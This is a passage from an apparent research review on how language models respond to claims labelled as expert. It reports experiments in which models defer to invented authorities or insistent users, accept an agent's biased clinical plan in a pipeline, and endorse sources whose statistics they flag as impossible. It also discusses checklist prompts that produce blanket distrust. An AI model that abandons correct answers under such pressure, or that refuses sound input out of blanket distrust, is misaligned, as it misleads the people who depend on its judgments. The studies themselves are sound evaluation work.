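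Asking one system repeatedly is a poor substitute for a second source. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from a small model. When all eight agreed, the answer was still wrong 13.4% of the time. They then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked again. Across their tests, wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but an unchanged one is only weak evidence of correctness, because most wrong answers did not change either. Correct answers were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as likely as wrong ones to stay the same.

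### Dismissing real agreement

Agreement between AI systems can be evidence even when the systems share errors. Kohli's nine judges were right 72% of the time by majority vote, but 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous. Independent judges would have done better still.

Agreement is most informative when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different developers solve problems without seeing one another's work. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the models never all gave the same wrong answer. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of graduate science questions and on 14% of the questions in a broad ten-option test. The answer "safe" has only one alternative, so the assistant would learn more by asking each system how much the first drug raises the level of the second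 in the blood. If both separately calculate a 40% rise, the match is hard to explain by chance. If both also misstate the same trial's date, copying is the more likely explanation.

Reports from the same source can still add evidence to each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each is right 65% of the time. They provide as much as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and one if the reports always match. A rule to count each source once is therefore right only in the last case. When Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol this rule, both followed it almost perfectly, and their estimates got worse on reports that shared a source label but had independent errors.

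Human experts share errors too, because they read the same textbooks and train in the same hospitals. By Kohli's measure, human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, more than the models but well below the number for fully independent annotators. When two pharmacists agree, the assistant should therefore consider how independent their judgments are, as it does with two AI systems.

If nobody can say how the two drug systems reached their verdicts, the assistant can still put bounds on the probability that the combination is safe. Unless the systems tend to err on different cases, that probability lies between 0.82, if one system simply copied the other, and 0.95, if they are fully independent. A decision that requires only 0.8 can go ahead anywhere in that range. Approving the combination requires odds of 20 to 1, which the two verdicts reach only if they are almost perfectly independent,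 so the assistant should refer the case to a pharmacist.

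## How models respond to claims labelled as expert

The calculations so far assume that the hospital assistant adjusts its belief to the reliability of its source. To test real models, researchers usually keep the question and suggested answer the same and change only the source named in the prompt, so any change in the model's answer is due to the label. They call it authority bias when a source's status sways a model more than it should, and conformity when a model moves towards an answer because others have given it. Identifying authority bias therefore requires a standard for how much a source's status should sway a model, which many of the experiments lack.

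### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) put yes-or-no questions to four large language models (LLMs): Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They took 300 questions from each of three datasets: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgment). To each question they added a line saying that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer. They randomly made that answer right half the time, so the line gave no information about which answer was correct.

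The table shows how often the models followed nine sources that were all wrong. The "no source" column gives the range of error rates across the four models when the prompt named no source.

| Dataset | Wrong with no source | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

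A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always matches a wrong source, whatever caused it, so a source's effect is the increase over the error rate without one. On BoolQ, nine wrong LLMs raised the models' error rate by only about 4 to 6 points over that rate, while nine wrong experts raised it by about 25. The effect of friends was within two points of the effect of LLMs on every dataset, so the word "expert" seems to explain the difference better than the fact that experts are human. No prompt described an expert AI system, so the results don't show whether a model would trust a pharmacist more than a specialist pharmacology model.

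Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the probabilities behind Llama's answers. On BoolQ, the average effect of nine wrong experts was equivalent to multiplying the odds of their answer by about 2,900. The figure was about 40 for nine LLMs and about 10 for nine friends.

In a second experiment, one human and one LLM gave opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed their own answer. On BoolQ, they did so in about 7% of trials when the human was an expert and 4% when the human was a friend. When they did change their answer, they sided with an expert 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. They sided with a friend only 28% to 40% of the time, choosing the LLM's answer more often.

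### Levels of expertise

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether a source's rank also matters. They gave eleven open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi-4 and Olmo 3.1, multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They then added a line endorsing one answer, attributed to a person at one of four ranks. In medicine, the ranks ran from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician.

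The pattern was clearest in a small DeepSeek-R1 model, which answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a physician did. It rose by 38 points when a physician endorsed the correct answer. A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer also made the model more confident.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Mammen and colleagues took each model's answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, without letting it reason first, even if it was built to reason. Qwen-2.5-14B got only 29.5% of the algebra questions right this way, and wrong endorsements at every level raised its accuracy by 11 to 19 points. A wrong endorsement can't make a model better at algebra, so the score without one probably understated what the model could do.

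In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) looked for where in a model a physician's answer replaces the model's own. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on medical questions that each model could answer correctly without a hint. A wrong hint from a physician lowered accuracy on these questions to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. Wrong hints from lower-ranking sources lowered accuracy less.

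A language model processes its input in layers, and a technique called the logit lens estimates which answer the model favours at each one. In Gemma, the source's rank made no measurable difference in the early layers. At layer 28 of 42, the physician's answer suddenly overtook the correct one, but the same answer from a lower-ranking source did not. The crossover came at layer 29 of 36 in Qwen and layer 17 of 32 in Llama.

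Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the correct answer. They base this on simple classifiers trained to identify the correct answer from the model's internal activity on questions without hints. In Gemma, on questions where the physician had changed the model's answer, these classifiers were right over 90% of the time before the crossover and about 5% of the time after it. This shows that the hinted answer now appears where the correct one used to. But the classifiers weren't trained on activity from prompts with hints, so the correct answer could survive in a form that they don't detect. In one example, Gemma reasoned step by step, worked out a diabetic patient's test results correctly, and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted its reasoning. A pharmacist would have to read the assistant's reasoning, not only its answer, to have a chance of catching such an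 error.

### Newer models

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Gemini-3.1-Pro and five open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. The study took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [wrong answer]". The note changed 45% to 88% of the correct answers in seven of the eight models. Gemini-3.1-Pro made no more errors than before, so capable models are not always this easy to sway. Most of these models are small or no longer recent. Developers have since released stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which Shao and colleagues tested on reports from shared sources.

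Kumar and Chopra also had the user claim to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the wrong answer. Most models followed the user less often than the verified source. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "verified" implies that somebody has checked the answer and "pretty sure" suggests some doubt. Experiments on the models' internal activity give better evidence that deference and sycophancy are separate. The researchers identified one pattern of activity associated with the source's endorsement and another with the user's, then removed each in turn.

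| Model | Pattern removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −70 points | −17 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −11 points | −42 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −78 points | +8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9 points | −16 points |

The two patterns were less clearly separate in OLMo-3.1-32B, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user pattern did. Still, training a model to stop flattering its users may not stop it from deferring to cited sources.

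Removing a more general authority pattern cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 43% to 5%. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model could still learn from correct sources afterwards, so the change may also have removed useful deference. It is also unclear how widely such a fix would work. When Joswin and colleagues added an average "physician" pattern to their smaller models, it changed almost no answers, although patterns specific to each question changed most answers.

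Labels matter less when a model can judge the content itself. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logical accuracy of news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. Each comment was either unlabelled or attributed to a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. People gave fallacious comments about 3.4 when the label named a human or a human with AI assistance, and 2.4 to 2.6 otherwise. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. However, these labels identified an author without claiming any expertise, and each comment set out its whole argument, whereas the hospital assistant receives only a conclusion. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence also lowers models' accuracy, so seeing the evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will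 judge a claim correctly.

### Titles in conversations and pipelines

In a longer exchange, a title can affect both the agent that holds it and the agent that listens. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two texts was better over 12 turns, using either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1. One agent had the role name "General Public" and the other had one of nine titles, such as Specialist, Judge or Mentor. The researchers compared the General Public agent's choices at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12 with the choice the titled agent made after first speaking at turn 2. With DeepSeek R1 and a Specialist, agreement on one dataset rose from 81% at turn 1 to 96% at turn 4, then stayed about the same.

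The specialist's arguments could have caused this rise, so Choi and colleagues ran a second experiment. They took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's role name. With GPT-4o, the second agent's choice matched the first agent's opening choice 91% of the time when both were General Public. When the second agent was called Specialist, Expert or Attorney, the match rate fell to between 61% and 66%.

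Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works through this imbalance, with the titled agent holding its position and the other agent remaining flexible, so that the two end up closer to the titled agent's view. The evidence for the last step is weaker. In the GPT-4o conversations with fixed wording, agreement rose by 4 to 11 points between turns 1 and 4 with the three expert titles, but it rose by 7.5 points with no title. With DeepSeek R1, it rose by 14 to 18 points with these titles and by 5 without one. Agreement had less room to rise in the pairs without a title, because they agreed so often at the start. Giving way was also not necessarily a mistake, since the researchers deliberately chose a task with no definite right answer.

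In the hospital, then, calling the pharmacology model a "specialist" could make the model itself less likely to reconsider its verdict when the assistant objects that the patient's kidneys are failing.

An agent's professional title can also make a later check fail. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of five agents that choose a patient's treatment. The second agent recommends the plan that clinical guidelines support. The third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommends a worse one. The fourth checks for procedural errors, and the fifth writes the final plan.

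The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the last two agents' prompts did not present the clinician as an authority. When their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, but also noted that authorities may be wrong, the final plan was the worse one in all ten runs. The 95% confidence intervals for the error rate are 0 to 31% without the description and 69% to 100% with it. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single pipeline.

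The number of agents that hold a view can also affect a pipeline's conclusion. In another of their experiments, seven agents that relied on popular news outlets and three that checked specialist sources assessed a false story. The agent that summarized their views called the story true in six of ten runs.

### When deference is a mistake

The researchers invented the experts in their prompts, but the models had no way to detect this. Someone who reads that nine domain experts agree on a different answer has good reason to doubt her own. Tests that use expert labels with no track record can measure how sensitive a model is to the word "expert", but not whether it defers too much, because that depends on how often such experts are right.

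In tests by Mammen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54% alone, 92% when a physician endorsed the correct answer and 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. If physicians had a 90% chance of being right on each question, the model would score about 85% with their endorsements. It would do better with endorsements than alone as long as physicians were right more than about 48% of the time. A test that uses only wrong endorsements would penalize all of this useful deference.

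In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) compare two simple rules for using a source that is right 80% of the time. Always consulting the source lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points, and never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points, compared with consulting it only when it would help. But no rule based on the source alone was best for any of the nine models they studied, because a source has to be more reliable to help a model that is already likely to be right. The assistant should therefore defer more on an unfamiliar pair of drugs than on a pair it knows well.

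Stating the source's accuracy in the prompt supplies the missing standard. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told models that a predictor was right with probability $r$ on questions with four options, and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. Its prediction then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

The ratio is 1 at an accuracy of 25%, which is chance, so a prediction with that accuracy should not change the odds. The ratio rises from about 0.16 at 5% to 57 at 95%, so the prediction's effect on the odds should become 361 times as large over that range. The effect grew only about 4.3 times in Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5 times in Gemma 4-E2B. Both models moved towards the predicted answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as zero.

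Given how the prompt describes the source, this is a mistake regardless of what real predictors are like. Both models also moved towards answers from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", although much less than towards answers that a user attributed to his dog. They could respond to more direct negative information, since they moved away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer. The result may not hold for large models, which Guo and colleagues did not test because collecting the hundreds of answers needed for each question would have been too expensive.

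None of these experiments both calls an AI system an expert and varies how often it is right. Two gave expert titles to AI agents, but Choi and colleagues used questions with no correct answer, and the senior clinician in the treatment pipeline was always wrong. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tests the effect of the label more directly. All eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, by an average of 5 to 31 points depending on the model. Calling the algorithm an "expert algorithm" raised their trust in it, while calling it an "LLM agent" lowered it. The models gave these ratings when asked, and the ratings may not match how the models treat advice.

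Other studies address reliability more directly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model receives advice from another LLM, with that LLM's accuracy given only as a figure in the prompt. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), researchers changed the actual accuracy of six AI advisors by feeding them increasing amounts of misleading information. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 learned from feedback to rate the advisors as less reliable. To test the hospital's problem, an experimenter could randomly give some of these advisors the title "specialist" and see whether the receiving model's trust depends on the title or the advisor's track record.

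## Discernment and blanket distrust

A model shows blanket distrust when it only tightens its criterion, in Kubsch's terms, and so accepts fewer appeals to expertise, whether sound or unsound. Discernment means accepting sound appeals more readily than unsound ones. An experiment that records only how often a model accepts false claims can't show whether the model has become more discerning or just more distrustful, because either change lowers the number.

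### Measuring discernment

Signal detection theory calculates sensitivity and criterion from two rates. Let $H$ be the rate at which a model accepts claims that are right, and $F$ the rate at which it accepts claims that are wrong. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, a rate of 0.80 becomes 0.84, and a rate of 0.20 becomes −0.84.

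The theory assumes that each claim produces some degree of conviction in the listener, and that the listener accepts the claim if the conviction exceeds a threshold. Right claims produce more conviction on average than wrong ones. The two kinds of claim form overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory takes to be equally wide. The distance between the peaks, $d'$, measures discernment. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks is $c$, which is negative when the listener accepts claims readily and positive when it is reluctant.

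The table compares three versions of the hospital assistant, each of which judges 100 right claims and 100 wrong ones.

| Assistant | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.55 | 80 |
| More distrustful | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 78 |
| More discerning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 40 |

The distrustful assistant accepts fewer than half as many wrong claims as the original, which would look like a great improvement in a test that used only wrong claims. But it also rejects 30 more right claims, and its $d'$ is almost unchanged. The discerning assistant accepts even fewer wrong claims and rejects no more right ones than the original.

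Blanket distrust is sometimes the best policy for a model that can't reliably tell right claims from wrong ones. Suppose half the claims are wrong and accepting a wrong one is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one. With a $d'$ of 0.58, the best threshold is so strict that the assistant would accept fewer than one right claim in a million, and the hospital would get almost no use from the pharmacology model. With a $d'$ of 1.68, the assistant could accept about 17% of the right claims and only 0.4% of the wrong ones.

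A model can't discern without information. Suppose the assistant receives 100 messages worded exactly like the coordinating agent's, and knows nothing else about the drugs or the source. Some of the verdicts are right and some are wrong, but the assistant has no basis for treating them differently. Wherever it sets its threshold, $H$ equals $F$ and $d'$ is 0. The assistant could get the information it needs from answers to the critical questions or from its own knowledge of the drugs.

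Researchers also have to decide when a model is mistaken to accept a claim. If they go by whether the claim is true, they penalize the model for believing an excellent source on the rare occasion when that source is wrong. Judging the quality of the evidence behind the appeal avoids this problem, but researchers then have to decide what good evidence is.

### Pressure from users

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied these measures to seven models. They asked each model questions in law, health, science, mathematics and other subjects, and kept those it answered the same way every time. A simulated user then pushed a wrong answer on up to 150 questions the model had answered correctly, and the right answer on up to 150 it had answered incorrectly. $F$ and $H$ are the rates at which the model adopted the user's answer in these two sets, respectively.

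The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise ("I'm a licensed professional in this field"), cited a textbook, or repeated the answer. When the user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna accepted the correction in 61% of cases where the user was right and 7% of cases where the user was wrong, for a $d'$ of 1.75. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 92% of valid corrections, but its $d'$ was only 0.48 because it also accepted 82% of invalid ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 99% and 97%, respectively, which is too close to 100% to estimate $d'$ reliably.

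Five of the seven models gave way more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four became less discerning. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. The user gave only the titles and never reported what the books said, but a model that knew the literature could have used the titles to tell the cases apart. DeepSeek instead adopted 93% of the right answers that came with a real book and 97% of the wrong answers that came with an invented one. With plain disagreement, it adopted 79% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones.

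Basta and colleagues then tried an instruction that resembles a short set of critical questions. They told the model to treat claims of expertise, insistence and popular agreement as reasons to re-check its answer, but not to change it. The model was to change its answer only if a specific argument or fact survived re-examination, and to ask for the user's reasoning if the user gave none. The table shows the effect on three models when the user claimed expertise.

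| Model | Instruction | Adopts right answers ($H$) | Adopts wrong answers ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 61% | 7% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Re-check | 32% | 1% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 99% | 97% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Re-check | 38% | 11% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 88% | 62% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Re-check | 87% | 78% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

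For every 100 questions of each kind, the instruction prevented 6 of GPT-6 Luna's wrong answers but also 29 of its corrections. The model's $d'$ hardly changed. The experiment could have missed a modest improvement, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the original value was wide (1.43 to 2.16). Ministral 3 3B may have got worse.

Only Llama's discernment improved reliably, and the improvement was clearest for citations. When the user cited a textbook, Llama adopted 94% of right answers and 89% of wrong ones with a simple warning not to just agree with the user. With the re-check instruction, it adopted 97% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Llama can't have simply become less willing to agree, because it would then have adopted fewer right answers too. It still accepted most of the wrong answers.

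The instruction could help little because the user's words, apart from the book titles, were the same whether the user was right or wrong. A model could tell which only by solving the problem again. Models asked a clarifying question in about 17% of conversations, and the scripted user never answered. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a model asks for evidence and gets none, as the hospital assistant might if the coordinating agent had nothing to send. It doesn't test whether good answers would have helped.

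The $d'$ values may also overstate the models' discernment. A model is probably less sure of the questions it gets wrong, so it would give way more easily on those even without evaluating the user's message. All the pressure came from users instead of AI systems. A user who claims to be a specialist appeals to both sycophancy and deference, and Kumar and Chopra's experiments suggest that these are partly separate inside a model. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how the same models would treat a claim from the pharmacology model.

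A second experiment gave the models something they could check. Each model played a customer-support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the customer had entered a valid code. The simulated customers claimed authority, cited sources, invoked popular agreement or repeated themselves. Five of the seven models never changed an address without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. Llama was one of the five, although it had abandoned nearly every correct answer under similar pressure.

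This is almost perfect discernment. The agent had a trustworthy report of the one fact that mattered and a rule for what to do in each case. A hospital could write a similar rule for its assistant, such as "pass on a safety verdict only if the registry lists this version as tested on patients with kidney failure". The rule would be only as reliable as the registry, and Basta and colleagues tested only one kind of request, but it would leave the assistant much less to judge.

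### Impossible statistics

In Pradhan and Goley's experiments, an attentive reader could have found the flaw in the message itself, though no system supplied a verification report. They showed six models workplace chats in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity, and asked for a single best estimate. In one chat, three sources put the share of a company's customers who stay at 45 to 48%, while an analyst who had studied 2,400 accounts put it at 75%.

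The analyst's message came in several versions. In one, the 95% confidence interval was 72 to 78%, and in another it was 74.97 to 75.03%. The second interval is impossibly narrow for a simple random sample of 2,400 accounts, which gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way. A margin of 0.03 points would require about 8 million accounts. The rest of the message was almost identical, so a model that gave both versions the same weight had either missed or ignored the flaw.

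Pradhan and Goley measured the weight on the analyst as

$$\frac{\text{model's estimate} - \text{average of the other sources}}{\text{analyst's estimate} - \text{average of the other sources}}.$$

The weight is 0 if the model's estimate matches the others' average and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. The others average 46% in this chat, so an estimate of 60.5% would give the analyst a weight of 0.5.

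When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of its reviews. The models also criticized every valid claim, so their discernment would have been zero if criticizing a claim counted as rejecting it, even though they could name the specific flaw.

In the group chat, this ability made much less difference. The models already gave the analyst considerable weight for describing a sound method. Valid statistics added more, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. The impossible statistics should have added nothing, and a careful reader might have trusted the analyst less because of them. When asked which source they would rely on most, the models chose the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time. But when the analyst described a method that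 didn't suit the problem, the models gave the claim little more weight than one with no method.

The 74% figure is an average over three subjects, and it combines different failures. In a marketing chat, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test could not produce a p-value below about 0.0003. The models failed to discount the source because they couldn't find this flaw, which they rarely noticed even when they saw the claim alone (0% to 23% of reviews).

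The other two subjects are more informative. In a public health chat, an epidemiologist estimated how many people had a disease and reported a correlation of either 0.71 or 0.97 between the model's predictions and clinical data. The higher value is implausible because measurement error limits the correlation to about 0.75. The table shows the focal source's share of the four sources' total influence, which would be 25% if all four had equal influence.

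| Model | Subject | Named the flaw when shown alone | Share with no statistics | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Customers | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Customers | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | Customers | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Disease | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Disease | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
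| GPT-5.4 | Disease | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

These three models gave the impossible interval almost no credit on the question about customers, but on the question about disease they gave the impossible correlation more credit than the valid one. The two Claude models named the flaw in nearly every review, so a failure to find it can't explain their result. Perhaps a very narrow interval looks odd at a glance, while a high correlation looks good unless the reader stops to think about measurement error.

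### Noticing a flaw and believing the source anyway

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of where the information was lost. Pradhan and Goley had another model classify whether each piece of reasoning questioned the impossible statistic and whether it still endorsed the source. They couldn't include GPT-5.4 because OpenAI doesn't release its reasoning. On the question about customers, Sonnet questioned the interval in 29% of cases but still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those, so it questioned the interval and withheld its endorsement only about 15% of the time. Opus questioned the interval in 15% of cases and endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. In the other two subjects, no model questioned the statistic more than about 6% of the time.

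In one example, Opus wrote that the epidemiologist's correlation of 0.97 "could reflect overfitting", meaning that a model fits its own data too closely to predict new data well. Opus then gave the epidemiologist the most weight and listed the same correlation as a reason. In another example, Qwen3 32B raised the possibility that the interval was a reporting error, then treated it as correct and adopted the analyst's exact figure.

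Most of the loss happened earlier, because the models usually didn't mention the flaw. These figures are approximate, because a human annotator and the classifying model agreed only moderately about which reasoning questioned the source, and a model's written reasoning may leave out things that affected its answer. But the four models that could also answer without reasoning first showed the same pattern when they did.

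Pradhan and Goley looked for the missing information inside Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to tell valid from impossible statistics on one subject, then tested them on another. The classifiers usually separated the two when the claim stood alone, but performed at about chance in the group chat. The models had not necessarily lost the information completely, since a classifier trained and tested on the customer question still separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo. The models may record each particular oddity without having a general signal that a number can't be right.

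### The checklist and blanket distrust

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the models' instructions. A generic one told them to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. A statistical one told them to verify that each source's statistics were internally consistent and to flag any that weren't. The most detailed was a checklist, with three checks to make before weighing a source:

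- whether the reported precision was consistent with the sample size;
- whether a correlation or effect was larger than such measurements allow;
- whether the method suited the study.

The checklist also instructed the models to give less weight to any source that failed a check, however authoritative it sounded. It described the kinds of flaws the researchers had planted, so it was far more helpful than any instruction a hospital could write in advance.

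Pradhan and Goley conclude that all this produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment", but their figures suggest otherwise. The table gives the weight on the focal source before and after the checklist, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Weight with impossible statistics | Weight with valid statistics | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
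| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The gap between the weight given to valid statistics and the weight given to impossible ones widened in all six models. In GPT-5.4, the weight on impossible statistics fell by nearly half, while the weight on valid ones barely changed. Opus and Sonnet also gave less weight to valid statistics, but their weight on impossible ones fell much more. Qwen and OLMo gave both kinds more weight than before, so blanket distrust can't explain their wider gap.

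The researchers reached a different conclusion because they set a stricter test, which required a model to trust impossible statistics less and valid ones more. The second assistant in a comparison could be far more discerning than the first and still fail this test because it had also become slightly more cautious. Haiku essentially met half of the test, since it gave more weight to valid statistics and about the same weight to impossible ones.

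This is still limited evidence for discernment. The results table has no confidence intervals for the changes, although six models are unlikely to have moved in the same direction by chance. The weights are averages rather than acceptance rates, so they can't be used to calculate $d'$. The less specific instructions also had much less effect. The statistical one widened Opus's gap from 0.01 to 0.20 but changed the other models' gaps by 0.04 or less. Telling a model to check whether the numbers add up seems less useful than telling it which numbers to compare.

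Walton's backup evidence question is closer to the statistical instruction than to the checklist. It directs the assistant to the evidence for the safety verdict, but not to the flaws that evidence might have. For a drug study, more useful questions might be whether the trial had enough patients to detect a rare reaction and whether any of them had failing kidneys.

### Recognizing the better source without following it

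Before a model can discount a source for impossible statistics, it has to notice that they are impossible. *What Counts as Evidence?* describes experiments that remove this difficulty by stating the relevant facts outright. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree, for example about where an object is or which version of a schedule applies. In the central test, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8.

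The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which account the model itself supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. The swap effect is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose an account once its source had the better record. It is 0 if the records make no difference and 100 if the model always chooses the account whose source has the better record.

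The scenarios have no official right answer, because even a good source can be wrong. But if nothing else separates the sources, a model that must choose should follow the source with the better record. If the records reflect the sources' real accuracy and there are two possible answers, a source that is right 7 times in 8 multiplies the odds of its answer by 7, while a source that is right half the time leaves them unchanged. The ideal swap effect is therefore close to 100.

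| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

These seven models were almost equally good at identifying the more reliable source, but differed as much as possible in whether they used that knowledge. When the scenarios swapped which source was more reliable, Qwen3.8-27B's choices didn't respond at all, while GPT-6 Sol's reversed every time. Occasional misreadings don't explain the small effects. Qwen3.5-27B's effect was 0.7 points both overall and in the scenarios where it identified the better source before and after the swap.

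Part of the difference may come from the models' settings. The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models used their providers' default settings. But GPT-5.4, one of the commercial models, showed an effect of only 6.3 points, so the settings can't explain the whole difference.

The assistant also needs to know more than which record is better to calculate how much to trust each source, because a likelihood ratio depends on the size of the difference. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B ranked unequal records correctly more than 99% of the time, but they recovered both sources' exact scores only 54.5% and 58.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B never correctly identified two records as equal.

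The experiments also tested whether models' choices depend on the independence of reports, which Walton's consistency question assumes. One design varied the sources' track records, the quality of the current evidence and whether the reports came from separate observations or a single shared one. Independence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-5.4's choices depended heavily on independence and hardly at all on track records, while GPT-6 Sol showed the opposite pattern.

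GPT-6 Sol did take independence into account in a simpler test, where its choices changed by 42.3 points depending on whether two speakers relayed the same observation or two separate ones. In the first design, the sources' records changed its choices by 94.3 points, which probably left little room for other effects. Testing only one of these designs would give the wrong idea of what the model can do.

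The simpler test also shows how well a model distinguishes repetition from new evidence. Qwen3.5-27B moved by 2.0 points when one report appeared twice, 5.7 when a second speaker relayed the same observation, and 58.7 when the second speaker had a separate observation. This is the right pattern, even though the model's choices barely depended on track records. Claude Opus 4.7 moved by 17.3 points for repetition and 27.0 for a separate observation. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that uses the answer to one critical question will use the answers to the others.

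### Stating how the evidence should count

The researchers behind *What Counts as Evidence?* then tried to make three Qwen models use what they knew. They compared the original scenarios with four versions that had something added:

- irrelevant material of similar length;
- a prose restatement of the facts about sources, records, evidence and timing;
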